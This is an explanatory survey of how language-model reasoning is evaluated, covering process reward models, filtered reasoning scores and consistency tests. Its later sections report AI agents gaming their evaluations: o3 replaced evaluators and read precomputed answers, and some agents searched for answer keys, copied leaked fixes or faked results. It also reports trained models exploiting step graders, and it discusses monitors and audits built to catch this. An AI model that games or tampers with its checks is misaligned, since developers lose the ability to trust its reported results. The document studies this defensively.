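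The two exceptions came when the researchers left out the lowest values, so the step-by-step models had to write traces with many more steps than any in training. On the first task they got 21.6% right, compared with 39.6% for the answer-only models. Learning to write valid steps therefore helped with strings that lay between familiar ones, but not with much longer procedures.

This experiment compares training methods rather than scores, but it does show that models with equal answer scores can differ greatly after a shift. It also shows that knowing whether a model has learned to work in steps can help predict the difference.

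### Reasoning scores for ordinary models

No program can check ordinary written reasoning this exactly, so people or other models have to grade it. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade the reasoning of nine open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and common sense. The grader marked each trace from 1 to 5 for internal consistency, logical flow, usefulness of the steps and factual accuracy. The paper rescales the average mark to a score from 0 to 100, so marks of 5, 4, 4 and 3 give 75.

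The researchers sampled 16 traces for each problem and kept the 10% in which the model was most confident. They measured confidence by the probabilities of the least likely tenth of the tokens in a trace, because a model's uncertainty is concentrated in a few tokens. The Filtered Reasoning Score (FRS) is the average score of a sample of these confident traces. The idea is that many systems act on a model's most confident attempt, so the quality of its other attempts matters less.

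Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, tied at 63.6% accuracy on MATH problems, but their process scores (FRS) were 94.0 and 77.5 respectively. The model with the higher FRS was also more accurate on each of the other five benchmarks, averaging 69% against 55%. In this case, FRS identified the better model only because it filters traces by confidence. When averaged over traces of all confidence levels, the process score was higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 79.5 to 74.8.

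#### Whether FRS predicts accuracy elsewhere

Across all the models, FRS on one benchmark had an average rank correlation of 0.416 with accuracy on another. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. Pathak and colleagues present the result as evidence that FRS captures reasoning ability that transfers. But they don't report how well accuracy itself transfers, and without that figure 0.416 is hard to interpret. Their tables of results contain enough information to calculate it:

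| Score on one benchmark | Average correlation with accuracy on the others | The same without Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Reasoning score, unfiltered | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| FRS | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Plain accuracy was the best of the three predictors, and FRS was the worst. The last column leaves out Gemma-7B, which scored lowest on every benchmark by all three measures. One very weak model can make any two scores look related, and much of FRS's correlation comes from Gemma-7B.

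Nine models are too few to be sure of the order. A single correlation of 0.42 across nine independent models would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.9. Averaging over many pairs of benchmarks reduces some of the noise, but the same nine models appear in every pair, and some are closely related. In addition, two of the benchmarks are sets of simple arithmetic problems, on which accuracy naturally transfers well. The figures therefore remove the main reason for thinking that FRS is the better predictor, but they don't prove that accuracy is.

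The grader also had the correct answer, so its scores don't measure process alone. Some of their correlation with accuracy may come from the answer key.

#### Faults that may not matter later

FRS penalises some faults that seem to have little to do with solving new problems. Phi-4-Reasoning often solved a problem correctly and then repeated "I'll produce answer" for thousands of characters. The repeated words were very predictable, so these traces ranked in the model's most confident tenth, where they got low marks. The model came sixth on FRS, although it had the highest average accuracy in the same sampled runs.

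Pathak and colleagues got the opposite result when they applied a process reward model (PRM) to traces of all confidence levels on the four mathematics benchmarks. The PRM ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first because each repeated line was acceptable as a step. Neither ranking has much to do with how Phi-4-Reasoning would approach an unfamiliar problem.

The grader can also mark down a habit that would be useful on hard problems. In one trace, the model has to find the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132 and add 11. It lists a few factors of each number, takes 4 as the largest they share and gets 15. It then rechecks this by factorising both numbers and finds that the greatest common factor is 12. It writes that it is confused, checks again by two methods and ends with the right answer, 23. The grader gave the trace 2 out of 5 on all four criteria. The trace is untidy, but a model that checks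 a doubtful result by another method may be safer on new problems than one that writes a short, clean solution and never checks it.

#### What FRS does predict

FRS did better at predicting whether confidence is a good way to choose between traces. For each of 54 combinations of model and benchmark, Pathak and colleagues measured how much the reasoning score improved when they chose the most confident trace instead of a random one. This improvement had a correlation of 0.49 with FRS. Its correlation was 0.01 with the unfiltered reasoning score and −0.13 with accuracy, so neither predicted it.

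This result is partly due to how the measures are defined, because both FRS and the improvement depend on the quality of the most confident traces. The correlation fell to 0.37 when a model from another company graded the improvement, which suggests that the shared grader had inflated it somewhat. On the mathematics benchmarks, a PRM applied to the same confident traces predicted the improvement as well as FRS, so the choice of traces seems to matter more than the choice of grader.

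A developer could use this to decide whether a system should act on a model's most confident attempt. But both measurements come from the same benchmarks, so this does not predict behaviour on unfamiliar problems.

Reasoning scores were also steadier than accuracy. When the researchers changed the prompt or the sampling method, rankings by reasoning score had an average correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.49 for rankings by accuracy. With only 25 problems, accuracy typically varied by about nine points and the reasoning score by less than four, though some of this gap is expected because scores on a scale vary less than right-or-wrong marks. A steady score helps compare models with fewer problems, but it can still measure something irrelevant to new problems, such as tidiness.

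### Repeated tries and close variants

Evaluators can also make answer tests more demanding. Asking the same question several times exposes lucky guesses, because a guess will seldom be right every time. Repetition won't expose a wrong rule that the model applies consistently, such as cancelling matching digits in a fraction, but a close variant of the question can do so without anyone reading the steps.

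Puduppully and colleagues tried a variant of this kind. Every training problem asks for the last quantity in the chain of calculations, such as the number of organs in a salt marsh. The researchers changed only the question in the test problems, asking about another quantity, such as the number of salivary glands of a manatee. The new question usually needs fewer steps, but accuracy on problems generated with 15 operations was 89.6%, compared with 98.8% for the original questions.

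This variant also cast doubt on a process score, the share of traces with no unnecessary steps. On the original questions at 15 operations, the model scored 99.9%, and the paper that introduced iGSM had taken the absence of such steps as evidence that models plan which quantities to calculate. But models trained on traces that calculated everything in the problem did the same and scored only 40%. The original model seems to have learned to leave out unnecessary steps largely from its training examples.

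When the researchers changed the question in problems with 20 operations, the share of correct solutions that contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. With longer problem texts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the quantity that the original question would have asked for. In the manatee problem, the model would tend to go on to calculate the organs, but rarely the walruses. It had partly learned to work towards the end of the chain, which can be distinguished from planning only when the question asks for a quantity in the middle.

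Variants can also change a question's format. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports that two instruction-tuned language models reproduced the expected output perfectly on familiar tasks, but the share of exact matches fell smoothly to almost zero as noise in the format rose to 30%. Exact match is a strict measure, since one wrong character counts as a failure, and heavy noise may also remove information the model needs. Still, the perfect score on familiar tasks did not predict how quickly performance would fall.

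#### Humanity's First Exam

The strongest current models also lose marks when a test demands consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four related ones. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

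The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each model could solve at least one question in every family, so a test that counted only its best attempt in each family would have given it 100%.

Much of the fall comes from requiring four correct attempts in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it meets that requirement 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time, so the lower score doesn't mean that the variants exposed a deep failure of understanding. But the score would have stayed near 97% if all the errors had been in the same few families. The errors must have been spread over many families, which makes them harder for a user to anticipate than a few known weak spots. Ríos-García and colleagues saw a much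 steeper fall when they repeated scientific tasks with older agents.

The stricter score is more informative for a user who will ask a model the same sort of question thousands of times. But it still only describes performance on these 20 subcategories of easy questions. The error rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that it would be surprising for a leading model to get wrong. Finding out whether models that are consistent on these questions are also more reliable in chemistry, for example, would require the same kind of test that any process score needs.

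Process grading could add to such a test by showing why a model failed, but only if the grader can compare the reasoning with the question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test. A model that overlooks one mug can count the rest correctly and explain its count clearly, so a grader who reads only the text would find nothing wrong. Similarly, someone who read only a trace about manatees couldn't tell that a step had used the wrong quantity.

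## How answer scores and step scores are gamed

In most of the comparisons so far, nobody had trained the models to raise the score being measured. A score becomes less reliable once developers train or select models on it (Goodhart's law), and evaluators have documented this for both answer scores and step scores. How much less reliable it becomes depends on how the score is calculated and whether the model can influence the calculation.

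### Guesses and leaked answers

Guessing is the mildest way to game an answer score. AssistantBench asks agents questions that require web searches and tells them to leave the answer blank if they can't find the information. In the logs behind *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), some agents got higher accuracy by guessing from common patterns than by searching. If only accuracy is measured, a wrong guess gets the same score as a blank.

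The same logs contained errors that lowered scores. One scaffold required agents to return an answer even when they had found nothing, and to flag it. Some agents explained why they were abstaining, and the benchmark treated the explanation as their answer.

A model can also learn a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a 2018 study of models trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. The models had learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia patients, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

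Leaked answers can inflate a score far more. SWE-bench Pro gives agents real software problems and runs tests on their repairs. In June 2026 the coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. According to Rogero, the model classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of deriving one. If that is right, only about 37% of the passes show the agent solving the problem itself. The score could be up to 2.7 times too high as a measure of problem-solving, but the agent might have solved some of the other problems without help. In ordinary programming work, finding an existing fix would still count as success.

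Agents sometimes look for the answer key. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and then searched for the encoded answers. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

Leaked solutions are more useful to an agent when the tests are faulty. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, OpenAI stopped using an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, partly because many of its tasks were broken and their tests might reject a correct solution. An agent that has seen the official fix can copy it to pass such a test, while one that solves the problem in its own way may fail.

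### Tampering with the check

Some agents interfere with the scoring. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several cases involving OpenAI's o3. One task asked for a fast program for a graphics processor. o3 wrote a program that found and returned the correct answer the scorer had already computed. The program also prevented the scorer from measuring the real running time. On a set of programming-contest problems, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that reported success every time.

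An early version of o3 gamed the score in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was about 30%, more than 43 times higher, and on one task every run eventually gamed the score. METR suggests several reasons for the difference: agents could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, the tasks may be harder, and the scaffolds were different.

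Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of these cases. After o3 produced the plan for the graphics program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

METR also tried changing the instructions on a task in which the agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. According to the scoring rule quoted by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, the score depends on the running time and counts only if the finished model's weights are close enough to those of a reference model. An agent that obtained the reference weights without doing the training would have a short running time and pass the weight check.

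| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, differences of this size could be chance. The instructions had no clear effect.

Rogero collects more cases that evaluators reported in 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software, so METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities. In July, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

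An agent can also pass a check without tampering with it. Shi and colleagues mention an agent that delivered a scaling law without running the experiments meant to support it.

#### Why the rates vary so much

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with answer rewards, so its high rate fits the idea that such training encourages gaming, though R1-Zero differs from the Claude models in many other ways. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks, so a model can do well on this benchmark without exploits.

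How often a model games its score depends as much on the task as on the model. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that METR caught GPT-5 gaming 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) on RE-Bench and HCAST. Its own rate on unambiguous programming tasks was 0.7%. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight coding models three times each on twenty tasks. More models tended to attempt gaming on tasks near the limit of what they could solve. The two tasks that no model tried to game were among those on which the models' scores varied least.

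What counts as gaming is also partly a matter of judgment. In one of those twenty tasks, the researchers' detector flagged every model for inspecting installed software, but this was ordinary engineering because the task was to repair a build system. When o3 tried to read an answer file that didn't exist, METR counted the attempts as gaming but acknowledged that they may not really be cheating.

For these reasons, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues against pooling the rates. It asks evaluators to report how many runs they made, whether the agent could inspect the tests, who decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted after they closed the loophole. Studies disagree about whether more capable models game more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for the GPT models, and *ImpossibleBench* found that they do, except for Claude models. *SpecBench* found that more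 capable models game less.

### Training on step scores

A model can game a learned step grader without access to the scoring software. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2024 AIME problems, with a process reward model's (PRM's) score as the only reward. They tried two PRMs.

| | Skywork PRM | Qwen PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a whole solution | Score of the last step | Score of the weakest step |
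| Reward during training | Rose from 0.1 to above 0.8 | Reached 1.0 within 100 updates |
| Right answers | At most 3–4% | Fell to 0% |
| What the model learned to write | Elaborate but flawed solutions | One sentence announcing a step-by-step solution |

The paper's abstract combines the two runs when it reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one problem.

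A model this small can solve hardly any AIME problems, so training could not have raised its accuracy much. The experiment is a good test of how high the reward can go without real improvement, but it gives little evidence about whether a PRM can help a model on problems it sometimes solves.

To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The original model's solutions scored 0.246 on average. The trained model's scored 0.641, but only 0.472 after rewording. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy had stayed near zero during training.

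A standard test of the grader would have missed this weakness. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the scores given by the Qwen PRM and a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. Style seemed to have little effect on the scores until training produced a style that raised them.

Some faults in the content also had little effect. Removing the question lowered the Qwen PRM's score by only 0.07 on average, although a solution can't be judged properly without knowing the problem. Adding an unjustified assumption lowered the Skywork PRM's score by only 0.15, but Qwen's by 0.78. For solutions paired with the wrong question, the paper's text describes Skywork as stricter, but its averages show a larger drop for Qwen.

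#### Optimised text

Tiwari and colleagues also searched for short pieces of text that would raise a PRM's score when added to a flawed solution. They optimised the text on eight solutions and then tested it on eight others.

| PRM | Scoring rule | Average score before | With 100 added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Last step | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | Last step | 0.320 | 0.377 |
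| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Weakest step | 0.287 | 0.245 |

They argue that the Qwen PRM resisted gaming because of its scoring rule, since raising one step's score doesn't help if another step is still weak. But the placement of the added text may also explain the difference. It came at the end of the solution for Skywork, where the last-step rule scores it directly, and before the solution for Qwen. The larger Skywork PRM also held up fairly well under the last-step rule, so the size of the grader may matter too.

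The weakest-step rule didn't protect against gaming during training, because the model could avoid weak steps by writing only one harmless sentence. This wasn't possible in the search for added text, where the flawed solution was always present.

### How other scoring rules were exploited

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a PRM that writes out a check of each step before giving a verdict on the solution. One of the rewards they tried was

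0.4 · (k/n) + 0.6 · y

Here n is the number of steps, k is the number the PRM accepts, and y is 1 if the final verdict is "yes" and 0 if "no". Suppose a solution has five steps, one of them wrong, and the verdict is "no". It scores 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the model splits the four good steps into nineteen, the solution scores 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38 with the same mistake.

The model learned to do this. A problem it solved in 19 steps early in training later took 39, with simple additions broken into several calculations. This reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared. Step counts also grew under another rule, which reinforced only accepted steps in successful solutions and penalised only rejected steps in failed ones. The PRM had trouble checking very long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong.

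A third rule had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step in a solution of K steps a reward of 1/K and compared that reward with the average over all the steps in 16 attempts at the problem. If fifteen attempts have ten correct steps each and the sixteenth has only one step, also correct, that step earns 1, each of the others earns 0.1, and the average is about 0.106. Training then strongly favours the one-step attempt and slightly discourages the other fifteen, although all their steps are right. The model learned to put its whole solution into one step. Dividing the reward by the number of steps seems to have been enough to cause this, since the rule had no separate penalty for extra steps.

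The most damaging trick, which didn't depend on counting steps, appeared when the researchers placed no limits on the format. The model attempted the problem, then added an unrelated one that it could solve. The PRM graded the added problem and gave full credit. The reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on MATH problems fell almost to zero. A grader that gave only a verdict, without checking each step, failed in the same way after about 400 updates.

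#### Empty answers and single steps

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares PRMs trained on the same solutions, one with human step labels and another with a language model's own estimates of where the first error was. The reward was approximately the score of the weakest step. A longer solution is more likely to contain a low-scoring step, so this rule encourages solutions with fewer steps.

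With the human-labelled PRM, a 7-billion-parameter model began writing empty or nearly empty answers after about 30 updates. These scored about 0.65, probably because the PRM's training data contained no empty solutions. After about 100 updates with the unsupervised PRM, the model learned to write one correct step and stop. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote that 2n − 7 is either 3 or −3. This correct step scored 0.99, but the model never gave the answer, 7.

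The researchers then trained a third PRM by the same method as the first but on labels from the second, and the model wrote a complete solution as one long step. This suggests that the labels influence which trick a model learns more than the PRM's training method does. The third trick is much less harmful than the other two because the reader still gets a solution.

Two models trained for mathematics completed all their runs with the unsupervised PRM and showed no signs of gaming. The smaller one averaged 47.3% on three tests, compared with 43.2% when it learned from answer checks. DeepSeek's statement that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking is therefore too strong for runs of this length (532 updates), though longer training might still have led to reward hacking.

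### Graders and confident prose

Persuasive writing can also influence model graders, as it did ProofGrader and the judges in Tu and colleagues' study. Training a model on a grader's score can strengthen the habits that earn undeserved marks. When Agrawal and colleagues used a PRM as the only reward, the gamed solutions kept to a tidy step-by-step format and overused stock words. The model's solution to one geometry problem was long and well organised, but its final answer was wrong.

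The rewording experiment gives the clearest evidence that wording alone can raise scores, because it left the mathematics unchanged. But its grader was a small PRM, so the 43% figure may not apply to the large general models that now do much of the grading.

According to Rogero, the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale for 72% of the exploits in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. These rationales often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. They help a careful reader find the exploit, but they could also persuade a lenient grader that nothing is wrong.

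### What the remedies achieve

#### Letting the answer check decide first

In the fallback method of Agrawal and colleagues, the answer check acts as a gate, and step scores count only when every attempt at a problem has failed. They tested the gate with two ways of using the step scores. These are the average accuracies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics tests:

| Use of the step scores | No gate | With the gate |
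|---|---|---|
| One reward for the whole solution | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

On GSM8K, the gate raised accuracy from 31% to 71% when the step scores were combined into a single reward. Answer checks alone averaged 24.8% across the six tests, so the gate mainly prevented damage, and the step scores then added two or three points. Giving each step separate credit also reduced the damage considerably, even without the gate.

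Adding a few answer checks is a weaker defence. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* added answer rewards on 10% of the training problems, but this didn't reliably delay gaming. One model began gaming the human-labelled PRM earlier with the answer rewards than without them.

The gate also doesn't prevent gaming of the answer check. If one attempt reaches the right answer by an invalid route and the others fail, the answer check still determines the reward, so the invalid attempt gets it. Requiring both a right answer and acceptable steps would address this, but only to the extent that the step grader can detect flaws behind right answers.

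#### Closing the loophole

Rahman and colleagues stopped their model from adding solved problems by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it. With that rule, training on the PRM's verdict raised average accuracy on six tests from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on answer checks. The lead over answer checks was only one problem on each of two AIME tests. Still, the PRM was at least as useful as an answer key under this rule, whereas the same kind of grader had earlier reduced accuracy almost to zero.

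METR similarly recommends for agents that developers repair the scoring function when a monitor detects an exploit, instead of punishing the model. Penalising a model when a monitor finds bad reasoning in its trace can teach the model to hide that reasoning and keep cheating.

Fixes for gaming don't always work. Rogero cites a report from the developers of the Qwen models. After they blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, their agents looked for other commands.

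#### Graders kept out of training

Scoring solutions with a grader that was not used in training can show whether a rise in the training grader's score reflects better solutions. Agrawal and colleagues scored their models' solutions with both the PRM used in training and another PRM, Math-Shepherd.

| Training reward | Score from the training PRM | Score from the other PRM | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
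| PRM score only | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| Answer check, with step scores as a fallback | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The two PRMs rank the models in opposite orders, which strongly suggests that the first model had learned the training PRM's quirks. But both models got almost the same share of answers right, so the second model's higher outside score doesn't prove that it reasoned better. The outside grader is also useful only while nobody trains on it. And if two graders overlook the same kind of error, both will miss the problem, as NVIDIA's graders did at the 2026 olympiad.

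In *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) added a reward from a grader that scores a model's internal activations and attention patterns instead of its text. They periodically retrained the grader on the model's latest attempts, which should make it harder for the model to exploit an outdated version. Combined with GRPO, the reward raised average accuracy from 33.4% to 34.8% for one small model and from 45.5% to 45.7% for a larger one. The grader's training labels again came from final answers. Rewarding internal patterns may also change them, which could make them less useful as an independent check.

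#### Credit for executed actions

Open-Endedness Bench gives credit for experiments the agent ran, not for claims about them. This rule should stop an agent from earning credit with empty text, but the benchmark's developers haven't yet tested it against an agent trained to beat it, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The rule wouldn't stop o3's methods, because replacing an evaluator is also an executed action, and a grader would have to judge what the action was for.

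#### Audits

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators should examine agents' logs as well as their scores, partly because a model's intentions often appear in its reasoning before it acts. Log analysis can also raise false alarms. *EvilGenie* reports that METR's model judge missed 16.7% of gamed runs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest ones. At those rates, an audit of the 789 GPT-5 runs would catch 15 of the 18 gamed runs and raise about 35 false alarms. The judge in *EvilGenie* missed the same share of gamed runs but wrongly flagged only 1% of honest ones, which would mean about eight false alarms. At either rate, people could review the flagged runs in a reasonable time.

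An audit can also measure a different outcome. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) examines agents that write fast programs for graphics processors. It compares each program's speed-up on the benchmark with its speed-up inside the training of a real model. A program that scored well only by exploiting the benchmark's timer would show a large gap. Evaluators can run this check without judging the agent's intentions, but they have to know what the program is for and spend the compute to run it there.

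### Comparing the two kinds of gaming

The step scores in these experiments could rise almost to their maximum without any improvement in the model. The Qwen PRM, for example, gave 1.0 to a model that solved nothing. An exact check of a mathematical answer is harder to game. If the model can't access the checker or the answer key, its score can rise only when it gives more right answers, though some may come from guesses or invalid reasoning. An agent that can tamper with the evaluator can raise its score without giving more right answers. In METR's tests, trivial programs received perfect accuracy scores after the evaluator was replaced.

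Some gaming of both answer scores and step scores is easy to spot, and some is hard. Anyone who opens an empty solution can see that something is wrong, but it takes an expert to spot an elaborate false derivation. RE-Bench scores have no fixed maximum, so METR could start its search for gaming with runs that scored suspiciously high. Many HCAST tasks are scored only as pass or fail, so a gamed pass gets the same score as an honest one.

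METR compared its two detection methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search for high scores found three gamed runs and a monitoring model found four, with two in common. If the methods miss cases independently, the true total was about six, one more than the five they found between them. Neither method seems to have been enough alone, though the numbers are tiny. It also helped METR that o3 described its exploits openly.

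Gaming of step scores is very easy to detect if developers plot the PRM's reward beside accuracy on problems with known answers. Such a plot would have made the gap in *Reward Under Attack* obvious within 100 updates. Detecting gaming of answer scores takes more work, because someone has to read the records, as Cursor's auditor did, and decide which methods were acceptable.

Open research problems have no answer key to compare with the step score. A grader kept out of training could still reveal a gap like the one between 0.51 and 0.03. But it could also give a low mark in error because the argument is unfamiliar, and the developer would need an expert, a formal proof or a new experiment to check whether the mark was right.
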